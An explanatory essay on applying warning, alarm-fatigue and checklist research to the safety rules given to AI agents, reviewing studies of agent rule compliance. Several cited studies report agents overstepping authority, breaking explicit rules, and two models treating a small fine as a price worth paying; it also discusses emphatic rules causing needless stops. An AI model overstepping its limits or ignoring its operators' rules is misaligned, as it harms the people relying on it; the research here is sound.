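# Warning salience, alarm fatigue and checklists: what human-factors research offers the design of AI agent specifications

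## Warnings, alarms and checklists, and what an AI agent reads

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with equipment and procedures. Part of the field deals with safety information that people receive but don't act on, such as a label that workers walk past, a hospital monitor that beeps so often that nurses stop reacting, or a checklist step that an experienced pilot skips. Researchers in aviation, medicine, product safety and the process industries (mostly oil refineries and chemical plants) have studied these failures for decades, and engineers have used their findings to design remedies.

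AI agents now take in safety information too. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email client. The people who run an agent write its rules in ordinary sentences, such as "never push to the main branch" or "ask before deleting production data". Agents often follow these rules but sometimes break them. An agent reads a rule rather differently from how a person reads a label, so the diagnoses and remedies of human-factors research may not apply to these breaches.

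### Four kinds of safety message

A warning is fixed information about a hazard. The label on a bottle of drain cleaner has the same words in a closed cupboard as when someone unscrews the cap. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, divide an effective warning into a signal word such as DANGER, a description of the hazard, the consequences of exposure, and directions for avoiding it. Safety engineers treat warnings as a last resort. Smith (2010), in *On-product Warnings as Reminders*, gives the usual order: design the hazard out, failing that guard it, and warn about whatever danger is left.

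An alarm, such as a smoke detector's, signals that something is happening now and that someone has to act. Two industrial standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, define the term narrowly, and *Alarm Management*, from the industrial-safety consultancy exida, explains the definition's three conditions. The signal has to reach the operator, so a limit that only writes to a log is not an alarm. It has to indicate a problem, which excludes a pump stopping in normal running. It also has to require a timely response. Many hospital alerts fail that last condition. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety site, cites more than 2 million alerts in one month from the monitors on 66 intensive-care beds, and adds that the vast majority of alerts generated by health-care technology are clinically inconsequential.

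A reminder cues something the person already knows, like a note reading "keys" on the front door. The same text can be a warning to one reader and a reminder to another. Smith had people install memory in a computer, a task in which static electricity is a hazard, and varied how long they saw the manual and whether the product had a warning label. Longer exposure to the manual raised compliance with its warnings, and so did the label. The two effects added up, which suggests that the label still increased compliance among people who had already read about the hazard.

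A checklist is a list of steps or items, such as a packing list for a holiday, that someone confirms one by one at a set moment. It differs from a set of instructions in that its user usually already knows how to do everything on it.

All four appear in an agent's work. "Never push to the main branch" is a warning in this sense, though it states no hazard or consequence. An error message about a full disk is an alarm. A note that the surrounding software inserts before a commit is a reminder, and "before you finish, run the tests, then update the changelog" is a short checklist. The agent receives all four as text in a single sequence, so they lack physical differences like those between a siren and a sticky note.

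### What an agent has in front of it

That sequence is the context, meaning all the text that a model can read when it produces its next output. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the full prompt again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

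At the first step, a Codex prompt begins with a system message, descriptions of the available tools, and the instructions that come with the model. The harness then adds a message about the sandbox (a restriction on which files and network addresses a program can reach), any developer instructions, the user's standing instructions, a note on the working directory, and finally the user's request. Most items have a role. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user, and assistant. Standing instructions have the user role and typically come from a rules file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the harness loads into a coding agent's context at the start of a session.

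Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative sizes for a session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The user asks the agent to fix a login bug, and it makes eight tool calls: four file reads, a search, two edits and a test run. Sizes in the table are in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. The last column assumes 200 calls at the session's average of about 1,470 tokens each.

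| Part of the context | Step 1 | After 8 calls | After 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,200 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| Rules files loaded at the start | 2,120 | 2,120 | 2,120 |
| Saved notes, environment, tool and skill listings | 1,530 | 1,530 | 1,530 |
| The user's request | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Tool results, the agent's own text, rules tied to particular files | 0 | 11,790 | about 295,000 |
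| Share taken by the rules files | 27% | 11% | 0.7% |

So the rules stay near the top while the text below them grows. An older 200,000-token window would overflow at around call 130. Recent Claude models have a million-token window, according to Anthropic's current documentation, so 200 calls of this size would fit. When the window fills up, the harness replaces the earlier history with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. An agent at step 200 may therefore be working from its system prompt, its rules file, a summary of its earlier work and the raw results of its last few dozen calls.

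One detail in Bolin's account is easy to pass over. Each new prompt contains the whole of the old one. A worker reads the safety manual once and has to carry it in memory from then on, whereas an agent gets the full text of its rules again at every step, as long as compaction has left it alone. (The harness does not reopen the file each time, and the provider can reuse earlier computation, but the rule is there in the input.)

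### Where the safety rules sit

An agent specification is the set of written rules an agent gets for its work. Its safety rules can sit at any level of the context, such as the vendor's system prompt, a permissions message, a company's policy document or the user's request. For coding agents, the rules file is the level that most users control. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 such files from 1,925 software projects for *Agent READMEs*. Median length ranged from about 335 words for Codex files to 535 for GitHub Copilot's, and the files grew by frequent small additions. Of the files they analysed for content, 75.9 percent covered test procedures and only 14.8 percent covered security. A survey of 99 practitioners, summarised in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), found that developers mostly revise rules to correct an agent's mistakes, usually by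 adding another prohibition.

Writing a rule in CLAUDE.md does not enforce it. Claude Code delivers the file as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic describes the contents as "context, not enforced configuration". Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, extracted 870 security-related rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files and checked whether each had a matching built-in control in Claude Code. "Do not run rails credentials" has a match, because a permission setting can block that exact command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none, because no built-in control can search the contents of a commit for secrets. Between 4 and 16 percent of the rules had a match, depending on how closely the control had to fit. The extraction found about two thirds of the eligible rules, so the range describes only those. Safety engineers prefer guards to warnings, but most of these rules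 are warnings with no built-in guard, and a team that wants one has to write its own.

Some rules never reach the agent's context. Many open-source projects keep a separate policy on contributions made with AI. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which agents without a reminder opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. In the other 335, the agents hadn't read the policy, so any failure to follow it can be explained without a theory of attention or memory. An investigator should always check first whether the agent received the rule. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice also starts by checking that the harness loaded the file.

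### Two meanings of attention

The word "attention" can mislead when we say that a model may not have paid attention to a rule in its context. In psychology, attention means selecting some information because capacity is limited. A driver who is watching a cyclist may not see a road sign, and the sign then has no effect on that driver.

In a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, attention is a calculation. For each token $i$ the network computes a score $s_{ij}$ against every token $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the scores into weights:

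$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The weights add up to 1 and set how much information from each token flows into the processing of token $i$. A large model repeats this computation many times in parallel in each layer. Under full attention of this kind, every token gets some weight, so nothing in the context goes unseen in the way the road sign did. A small weight also doesn't prove that the model neglected a rule, since the rule may have had its effect through another part of the network.

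Anthropic's essay on context engineering likens the arrangement to human working memory and describes an "attention budget" that every added token depletes. This is partly right, because the attention weights share a fixed total. But how much weight a rule loses as tokens are added depends on the scores. If one relevant token scores 10 and all the others score 0, it gets a weight of 0.69 among 10,000 others but only 0.18 among 100,000. With a score of 15, it would still get 0.97 among 100,000. Which case applies depends on the model's training, so only experiments on behaviour can show whether long contexts make agents overlook rules.

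### Separating sensitivity from caution

Such experiments need a way of scoring behaviour that does not reward an agent merely for being timid, and signal detection theory provides one. NYU's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of lecture notes, introduces the theory with a radiologist who searches a scan for a tumour. If there is a tumour, answering yes is a hit and answering no is a miss. If there is no tumour, a yes is a false alarm and a no is a correct rejection. The hit rate $H$ is the share of scans with a tumour that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of scans without one that get a yes.

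The theory assumes that each scan gives the observer some amount of evidence, more on average when a tumour is there, and that the observer answers yes above some threshold, the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to recover two separate quantities from the two rates:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

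Here $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.9332) = 1.5$. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the observer can tell the two kinds of scan apart. The criterion, $c$, is negative if the observer leans towards yes and positive if the observer leans towards no.

Two hypothetical radiologists, Ana and Ben, are equally good at telling tumours from healthy scans, but Ana reports tumours more readily. Ana has a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085, which gives $z$ values of 1.5 and −0.5, hence $d' = 2$ and $c = -0.5$. Ben's rates are 0.6915 and 0.0668, with $z$ values of 0.5 and −1.5, hence $d' = 2$ and $c = +0.5$. Out of 100 tumours Ana finds 93 and Ben 69, but she also flags 31 of every 100 healthy patients, against his 7. A hospital that counted only hits would wrongly conclude that Ana is the better reader of scans.

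For the rule "ask before deleting production data", the signal is a deletion that touches production data, and a yes is stopping to ask. The compliance rate, the share of opportunities on which the agent follows the rule, is the hit rate. Suppose an author rewrites the rule in capital letters and compliance rises from 69 to 93 percent. The agent may have become better at recognising production data. Or it may have become more willing to stop and ask in general, so that it now interrupts its user over every third temporary file. Instructions can have this second effect on people. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which the wording of jury instructions on reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent. A test that includes no harmless deletions cannot distinguish the two outcomes.

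The measure $d'$ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence follows normal distributions of equal spread. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 also makes $z$ infinite. WISE's *Signal Detection*, a statistics tutorial, gives a conventional fix of capping the rate at $(N-1)/N$ for $N$ trials, so that 50 hits out of 50 count as 0.98.

### Five explanations for one broken rule

Even a careful score measures only the size of a failure. Warning researchers use stage models to find the cause. Wogalter and colleagues present one called the Communication-Human Information Processing model, which follows a message from its source through a channel to a receiver, who has to notice it, understand it, find it credible and be motivated enough to act. A message can fail at any stage. The receiver can also forget it, as when someone understands a label on Monday but acts against it on Friday.

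Suppose the rule about production data is near the top of the context, and at step 200 the agent deletes a production table without asking. The agent may never have noticed the rule, meaning that the rule made no difference to anything it did. In that case, moving or marking the rule would have helped. The agent may have forgotten the rule, if it asked properly at step 20 and could still have quoted the rule on request but did not apply it at step 200. Or it may have discounted one more alert out of distrust, if the session was full of alerts about production data that all turned out to concern test copies.

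An agent can also break a rule because something else in the context outweighs it, such as a user's noon deadline or a conflicting instruction. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes transcripts of sessions by the company's own staff, in which some requests contained one instruction that left documentation to the agent's judgement and another that forbade comments outright. Or the agent may have misunderstood the rule, taking "production" to mean only the live website when the author also meant last year's billing records.

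When an agent has a rule in its context and does not follow it, it may have failed to notice the rule, forgotten it, distrusted it, let something else outweigh it, or misunderstood it. These five cases look identical from outside, because in each one the rule was present and the table is missing. But they need different remedies, and some remedies would make another case worse. Repeating a rule in capitals may help an agent that overlooked it, but does nothing for one that misread "production". Decades of experiments have at least partly separated these causes in people. Researchers have barely begun to do the same for agents, and some of the five causes may have no counterpart in a language model.

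## Salience: how place, form and wording decide whether a warning is followed

Salience is how strongly a piece of information stands out from what surrounds it, through its place, form or wording. Examples are a red label on a white bottle and a sentence in capitals on a page of ordinary text. Making a warning more salient helps if people were missing it, but won't change much if they read it and didn't believe it.

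### From the warning to the action

Conzola and Wogalter (2001) organised the research on workplace warnings around the stages of the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model. Suppose a can of floor varnish gives off flammable vapour, and the maker wants buyers to put out all flames before opening it.

For a warning on varnish, the source is the manufacturer. The warning fails at this stage if the manufacturer leaves out the hazard or if buyers distrust the company. Wogalter and colleagues cite experiments in which the stated source of a warning changed how believable people found it. The channel is the printed label, and it fails if someone pours the varnish into an unlabeled jar.

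The remaining stages happen inside the buyer. Attention requires the buyer to look at the label and then keep looking long enough to take in the text. Clutter keeps people from finding a warning, and a long paragraph makes them stop reading. Comprehension fails if the buyer doesn't realise that a boiler's pilot light counts as a flame. Beliefs are the obstacle for a decorator who has varnished fifty floors with the boiler running and never had a fire. Motivation fails if turning off the boiler means a night without heating. Behaviour, the last stage, fails if the buyer is willing but the boiler is in a landlord's locked cupboard.

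These stages don't run strictly in order. People who know a product well are less likely to notice its warnings, so what they already believe about the product can keep them from reading the label.

### Design rules for product warnings

With all four standard components, the varnish label might read: "DANGER. Vapour can ignite. Severe burns can result. Put out all flames and pilot lights before opening." Wogalter and colleagues advise writers to be explicit about each component. A label that specifies severe lung injury works better than one that mentions only injury, and more explicit warnings are associated with stronger intentions to be careful and more use of protective equipment. Writers can omit a component if the others make it obvious.

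A warning works best close to the hazard in both space and time. Wogalter and colleagues report an experiment with a file cabinet in which 98 percent of participants noticed a warning on the cabinet itself. People are also more likely to notice, recall and follow a warning that they have to move by hand before they can use the product. Results for instruction leaflets conflict. In some experiments a warning worked better before the instructions, and in others it worked better among them. Directions should also take little effort to follow. More people will wear goggles that hang beside the machine than goggles from a storeroom across the yard.

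The evidence for signal words and colour is weaker than their prominence on real labels suggests. People rank DANGER as the most serious signal word and NOTICE as the least, but they hardly distinguish WARNING from CAUTION. Red print and thick coloured borders make more people look at a warning, and people perceive more hazard when labels are coloured. But these studies measured looking and rating, which come well before behaviour in the model. Much of the field relies on ratings and stated intentions because measuring compliance is expensive and sometimes dangerous.

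When time is short, spelling out every warning leaves less time for others. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people monitored 24 changing readings from four drones with the help of a voice assistant. One assistant named every problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low". The other said only "battery low" if the participant's briefing had already covered the problem, which left time for further alerts. Participants understood the short alerts almost as reliably as the full ones and detected more problems overall. The assistant also chose which problems to mention, so the improvement wasn't due to brevity alone. An AI agent doesn't have to wait for a voice to finish, so the argument for leaving things out of its rules is weaker.

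### Does standing out help by itself?

Plain text has no colour or print size, so an author who wants a rule to stand out to an agent has to use position, markers such as capitals, or wording. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) separates the effect of standing out from the effect of meaning by measuring how often five models followed an instruction with various prefixes. On average, they followed it 3.8 percent of the time with no prefix and 26.3 percent with a prefix of lorem ipsum, the dummy Latin used as filler text. Prefixes that appealed to a hierarchy raised the rate to 55.1 percent, and the other meaningful kinds raised it to between 38 and 45 percent.

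So meaningless text can draw a model towards the instruction behind it, and relevant text does so more strongly. But these models were answering prompts, and agents working on long tasks may behave differently.

### One rule in four wordings

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of how wording affects whether agents follow a rule. They took 86 programming tasks from 10 software projects that already had a rules file, and added one rule as the last line of each file. The rule required the comment "# @tracked" under the opening line of every Python function that the agent added or changed, so a program could check compliance.

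The direct order told the agent to add the comment. A second wording added the reason that a code-audit system uses the comment to find functions an agent has touched. The conditional wording began "If you add or modify a Python function", and the prohibition began "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment". Four harness-model pairs each did every task three times under each wording, for 4,128 sessions in all. A session counted as compliant only if every relevant function had the comment.

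| Wording | Opus 5 in Claude Code | Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | gpt-oss-120b in qwen-code | Qwen3-Coder-Next in qwen-code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Order with reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Conditional | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibition | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| χ² (3 df) | 17.68 | 102.02 | 59.62 | 3.33 |
| p | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.343 |

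The last two rows come from a Friedman test, which ranks the four wordings within each task and checks whether the ranks differ by more than chance. They did for every pair except Qwen3-Coder-Next, which almost never complied. In the other three pairs, the conditional did worse than both the direct order and the order with a reason. Adding a reason to the direct order made no difference for Opus 5, lowered compliance by 22 points for Sonnet 5 and tripled it for gpt-oss-120b. The prohibition did significantly worse than both orders for Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b, but not for Opus 5.

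The main weakness is that each style consisted of a single sentence. The sentences also differ in length and vocabulary, so a gap between styles may come from those differences. The prohibition is particularly odd because it demands an action, adding a comment, by banning its omission. We can therefore infer little from Sonnet 5's 17 percent about an ordinary ban such as "never push to the main branch".

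Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents follow a conditional instruction less often than a direct order because they first have to judge whether the condition holds. But the direct order covers only functions that the agent adds or changes, so the agent has to make the same judgement. The all-or-nothing scoring also magnifies small differences. If an agent marks each function independently with probability 0.95, it passes a session with five functions with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. At 0.90 per function, that falls to 0.59, so a 5-point gap per function becomes an 18-point gap per session.

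Even so, a spread of 54 points in Sonnet 5 is hard to dismiss, since the rule, its position and the surrounding file stayed the same. In Opus 5, the spread across the same four sentences was only 14 points. An author who tunes a rule's wording on one model can't assume it will work as well on another.

### Moving the rule around the file

Advice about rules files often concerns structure, such as keeping them short or putting important rules first. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested this with nearly the same marker across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without a rules file, the agent never produced the marker, so any compliance came from the rule. McMillan scored compliance per function, so the levels below can't be compared with those of Tsuchida and colleagues.

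Compliance was 60, 65, 68 and 64 percent in files of 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines. With the rule at five successive positions in a 250-line file, from line 2 to the last line, compliance was 68, 63, 64, 64 and 62 percent. Splitting the instructions over several files made no detectable difference, and neither did adding a second file that forbade such comments inside functions (63.7 percent compliance without it, 64.1 percent with it).

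Failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none. McMillan also computed Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, for file length and the contradictory file. These favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 and 19 to 1, respectively. The findings for position and splitting lack such support, and the data for those two rule out only differences larger than about 6 points.

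The task did matter. Compliance was 71 percent when the agent built a new dashboard but 45 percent when it refactored a sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as the session went on. The odds of compliance were about 5.6 percent lower for each additional function, though the decline was uneven and one large task showed no overall trend. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis.

About two thirds of the sessions contained an omission, and in those the first one typically came at the fourth function. In at least half of them, then, the agent had already followed the rule three times. It had clearly registered the rule, so a more salient position in the file would not have addressed the cause of the failure. McMillan's experiment also doesn't test the product-safety rule that a warning should be close to the hazard, because every position in a rules file is near the start of the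 context. Whether reminders help at the end of the context, near the next action, is a separate question about memory.

### Commands, reasons and penalties

Models can be much more likely to follow a rule that sounds like an order. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged 2,800 dollars, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged 5,200 dollars and delivered more slowly. When the system prompt stated that a regulation "now requires" certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When it mentioned only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation for such purchases, compliance ranged from 100 percent in Qwen 3.5 Flash to 19 percent in GLM 4.7 Flash. The softer sentence, as quoted in the paper,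 also omits which suppliers qualify, so the missing information may explain some of the drop.

*Imperative Interference* (2026) recommends the opposite, stating facts instead of issuing commands, because commands interact differently in different languages. Most of its evidence comes from one model judging its own outputs, so the purchasing experiment deserves more weight.

Okamoto and colleagues also tested the effect of stating a consequence by adding to the firm version that an audit was unlikely and the fine was 2,400 dollars. Compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent in Gemma 4 31B, while five other models stayed at 100 percent. When the fine was large and likely, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100 percent. Each figure rests on at most 25 trials, but drops this large are well outside the margin of error. These two models seem to have treated a small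 fine as a price worth paying, as some people do.

The rule that a warning should state consequences may still hold despite this result. A product label describes the injury that the precaution prevents, while the purchasing prompt described a penalty for getting caught. An author can say that deleted records are unrecoverable without mentioning punishment. No experiment here compares the two kinds of consequence directly.

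### Why vendors advise against shouting

Capitals and words like CRITICAL are the closest thing in a prompt to a signal word in red. Earlier models often failed to use a tool when they should have, so developers wrote lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...". Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so the same lines may make them use the tool when there is no need. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends toning such lines down to "Use this tool when...".

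In signal detection terms, the emphatic wording shifts the criterion towards yes. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared 72 system prompts with no system prompt, and reports that the prompts changed models' overall tendency towards one response more than their ability to tell cases apart. An emphatic safety rule may also gain compliance by shifting the criterion.

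Anthropic's advice, though, is about tools and about two models that it has since replaced. Its guide tells developers to test such advice before applying it to other models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* reserves words such as ALWAYS, NEVER and must for rules that hold without exception, including safety rules. For matters of judgement, such as when to search, it recommends decision rules.

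In July 2026, Anthropic reported removing over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models with no measurable loss on coding evaluations. Some of the old rules had been too strong, such as the instruction to write almost no comments, which was wrong for complex code that needed them. But a coding evaluation may not detect the loss of a rule that prevents one disastrous deletion in ten thousand sessions, so this result is a poor reason to remove safety rules.

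### A general reminder to be careful

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tested a safety reminder on 12 models in 1,072 simulated work scenarios. Another model played a user who pressed the agent to cut corners. In the Trust condition, the researchers told the agent in its prompt that it was "trusted to operate independently" within its normal scope. In the Warning condition, they told it that "Actions outside normal operations are rare and strictly prohibited" and that it should attend to the safety risks of its own actions. Across both conditions, a judging model rated 47.1 percent of episodes unsafe.

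The Warning text lowered that rate for most models, and substantially for several with medium or high rates. The Claude models had little room to improve, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were unsafe in fewer than 10 percent of episodes overall. Reminders can still help a model that already behaves well. Anthropic found that safety instructions in its chat product's system prompt further improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, which was already good.

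The reminder's effect also depended on the type of risk. Agents overstepped their authority and pursued the wrong goal less often, but for most models the reminder did little against misleading information. In one scenario, a summary states that a building has passed all its inspections, while the source records show that the fire inspection is still open. An agent that relies on the summary has no indication that closing the permit is dangerous, and a reminder to mind the risks doesn't direct it to the source records. In C-HIP terms, the Warning text names no specific hazard and gives no specific instruction.

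The size of the benefit is also uncertain because the comparison had no neutral condition. The Trust text permits the agent to act alone, so part of the difference may come from withholding that permission.

### Rewriting a caution

Here is a caution of a familiar kind, somewhere in the middle of a rules file:

> CRITICAL: You MUST be EXTREMELY careful with production data!!! NEVER do anything destructive without permission. Violations will be logged and penalised.

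A better version would go in the description of the tool that runs database commands:

> Ask the user before every command that deletes or overwrites rows in `shop_live` or `billing_archive`. Show the command and the number of rows it affects, and continue with other work until the user answers. These databases have no backup, so deleted rows can't be recovered. You can delete tables in `shop_test` without asking.

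The new text replaces "be careful" with a specific action. Research on product warnings supports explicit directions, and the general reminder in ForesightSafety-SAGE had the least effect where agents failed to recognise the danger. The new text also names the databases instead of using the term "production data", because an agent might assume that term excludes last year's billing records.

The rule is now a direct order, which beat the conditional wording in three of the four pairs that Tsuchida and colleagues tested. It no longer uses capitals, because emphasis can make an agent stop for harmless actions too. The line about `shop_test` guards against the same problem. A single "never" would still be defensible by OpenAI's criterion, since the rule has no exceptions.

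The rule states a harm instead of a threat because a stated penalty lowered compliance in several of the models tested on purchasing. The evidence for giving a reason is mixed. Anthropic recommends it because Claude can generalise from an explanation, which would help with a third database that the rule doesn't list. But Sonnet 5 followed the marker rule less often when it came with a reason, so a team that uses that model should also test the rule without the sentence about backups. Letting the agent continue with other work makes compliance easier. This principle comes from research on people, and none of these agent experiments tested it.

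The tool description is the closest equivalent of a label on the file cabinet. Anthropic moved Claude Code's instructions on using tools from the main system prompt into the tool descriptions. Judging by McMillan's results, moving the old caution to the top of the rules file would probably have made little difference.

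## Over-warning: what each added caution costs the others

Over-warning means adding cautions until the set protects people less than a shorter one would. Suppose the maker of a floor varnish prints nineteen more lines under its warning about flames, including "do not drink" and "full cans are heavy". People use "over-warning" for several different problems that this can cause.

Each warning becomes less effective as more are added, because they compete for the buyer's attention. This is called dilution. A buyer who reads only three lines before opening the can may miss the most important ones. The label also loses credibility, because the line about heavy cans makes it seem to warn about everything. (Most research on lost credibility concerns false alarms.) Two lines may conflict, as when one tells the buyer to open the windows against fumes and another to close them against dust. The buyer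 may also follow the warnings so thoroughly that the job suffers, for instance by giving up on varnish and leaving the stairs to rot.

Buyers who miss or disbelieve a warning take too little care, while those who over-comply take too much. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the list. A list of $n$ rules contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 20 rules have 190 pairs that could clash and 40 rules have 780.

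### The argument from product-liability law

In the United States, someone hurt by a product can sue its maker for failing to warn. After an accident, a lawyer can often name a sentence that might have prevented it and would have cost almost nothing to print. Aaron Twerski and three colleagues objected to this reasoning in a 1976 article, *The Use and Abuse of Warnings in Products Liability*. They argued that the real burden of a warning falls on readers, because every warning about a remote or trivial risk takes up some of their limited attention. Frantz and colleagues raised a similar concern with product-safety researchers in 1999.

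California's Proposition 65 is the usual example of over-warning. Since the 1980s, this law has required businesses to warn people before exposing them to any listed chemical that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. The list now has about 900 chemicals. A business that omits a required warning risks a lawsuit, while a needless warning costs it little, so many put up signs to be safe. Critics point out that the signs use much the same words for slight and serious exposures, so readers can't tell which are which. Defenders reply that the law can work even if nobody reads the signs, because some manufacturers remove a listed chemical to avoid printing the warning.

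There is less experimental evidence for dilution in people than this debate suggests. Experiments show that people find warnings less easily on cluttered labels, which supports parts of the mechanism. Short-term memory is also limited, and *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) recounts that psychologists first put its capacity at about seven items and later at about four. But a label stays on the product, so its reader doesn't have to memorize it. A direct test would keep one warning fixed, add others around it, and count how many people still follow the first. Few researchers have done this with real behaviour, and there is no accepted figure for how much each added warning reduces compliance with the others.

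### Hundreds of rules at once

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on writing a business report under 10 to 500 instructions, each requiring the report to include a particular word. A program checked what share of the required words appeared. With 500 instructions, the best model included 68 percent of them.

The models' performance declined in three ways. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem before they answer, stayed nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, then got worse and varied increasingly between runs (threshold decay). GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined at a steady rate (linear decay). Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped steeply after a few instructions and levelled off between 7 and 15 percent (exponential decay).

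At around 150 to 200 instructions, where position in the list mattered most, models broke late instructions more often than early ones. The difference shrank above 300. Some of the decline in compliance may also reflect a lack of room in the output. At 500 instructions, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be one the instructions required.

These figures are out of date. In May 2026 the monitoring company Arize repeated the test on three of the original models, with similar results, and then on newer ones. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that the newer models included every word when given 500. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99 percent up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro started dropping words at around 750. Advice to stay below 150 or 200 instructions is usually based on the older results.

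Including a word is an unusually easy rule to follow, though. The model can work down the list as it writes, and every item applies to the task. An agent, by contrast, has to recognise which of its rules apply to the next command.

Kutomanov set a harder test in October 2026. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, had to copy out a meaningless text while following rules for replacing one word with another. It could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95 percent of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. A November follow-up, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026), tested seven models, most of them small, and found capacities between 10 and 36 rules. It defined capacity at 50 percent correct instead of 95, so those numbers aren't comparable with October's.

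The follow-up also covers a kind of error that the October scoring had ignored. GPT-4o mini sometimes inserted a replacement word where no rule called for one, which Kutomanov calls a misfire. Among the answers whose lines still matched the original, wrongly changed words outnumbered failed replacements, and 95 percent of the wrong changes were misfires. In two thirds of the answers with wrong changes, every required replacement was correct, so these answers would get a perfect score if only rules kept were counted. This small-scale form of over-compliance occurred even in tasks with a single rule, so having many rules can't be its only cause.

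### Keeping each rule and keeping all of them

Suppose an agent keeps each of 80 rules 99 percent of the time, and its lapses are independent of one another. The probability that it keeps all 80 in a session is

$$0.99^{80} \approx 0.45$$

If an agent keeps each of 80 rules in 99 percent of sessions, and breaches are independent, more than half of its sessions will contain a breach, even though adding rules has not made it less likely to keep any one of them. A fall in the share of sessions where the agent keeps every rule is therefore not, by itself, evidence of dilution, which would mean that it keeps each rule less often as the list gets longer. To keep all 80 rules in 99 percent of sessions, the agent would need to keep each one 99.987 percent of the time.

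If compliance with each rule is independent, the joint rate is the product of the separate rates, so when rules differ in difficulty, a few hard ones lower it the most. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given one instruction at a time, always obeyed a ban on commas but wrote the required number of sentences only 73 percent of the time. The sentence-count rule alone would then lower the joint rate as much as 31 rules that the model follows 99 percent of the time.

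Newer models still do badly on the joint measure. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same, such as an exact closing sentence and a fixed number of paragraphs, and the rest required or banned particular words. At 80 rules, three of the models never followed every rule in an essay. Gemini Flash followed them all in 1.9 percent of its essays and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in 0.6 percent, so only 4 of the 800 essays were perfect. At 120 rules or more, none were.

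The results for Claude Sonnet 5 can show whether dilution occurred. The third column below assumes that the average per-rule rate stays at its 10-rule level, and the last column gives the per-rule rate that would produce the observed result. Both columns assume independence.

| Rules | Essays that kept all rules | Expected without dilution | Implied rate per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 99.4% |
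| 20 | 75.0% | 88.0% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 77.4% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 59.9% | about 95% or less |

Having more rules to satisfy explains only part of the collapse, because the implied compliance rate per rule also falls. The added word rules are easier than the five fixed ones, so they should have raised that average. Each rule may get less attention as the list grows, but the rules also make each other harder to follow, since each required word has to fit into an essay of limited length without changing the paragraph count. Eliav's experiment can't separate these two causes.

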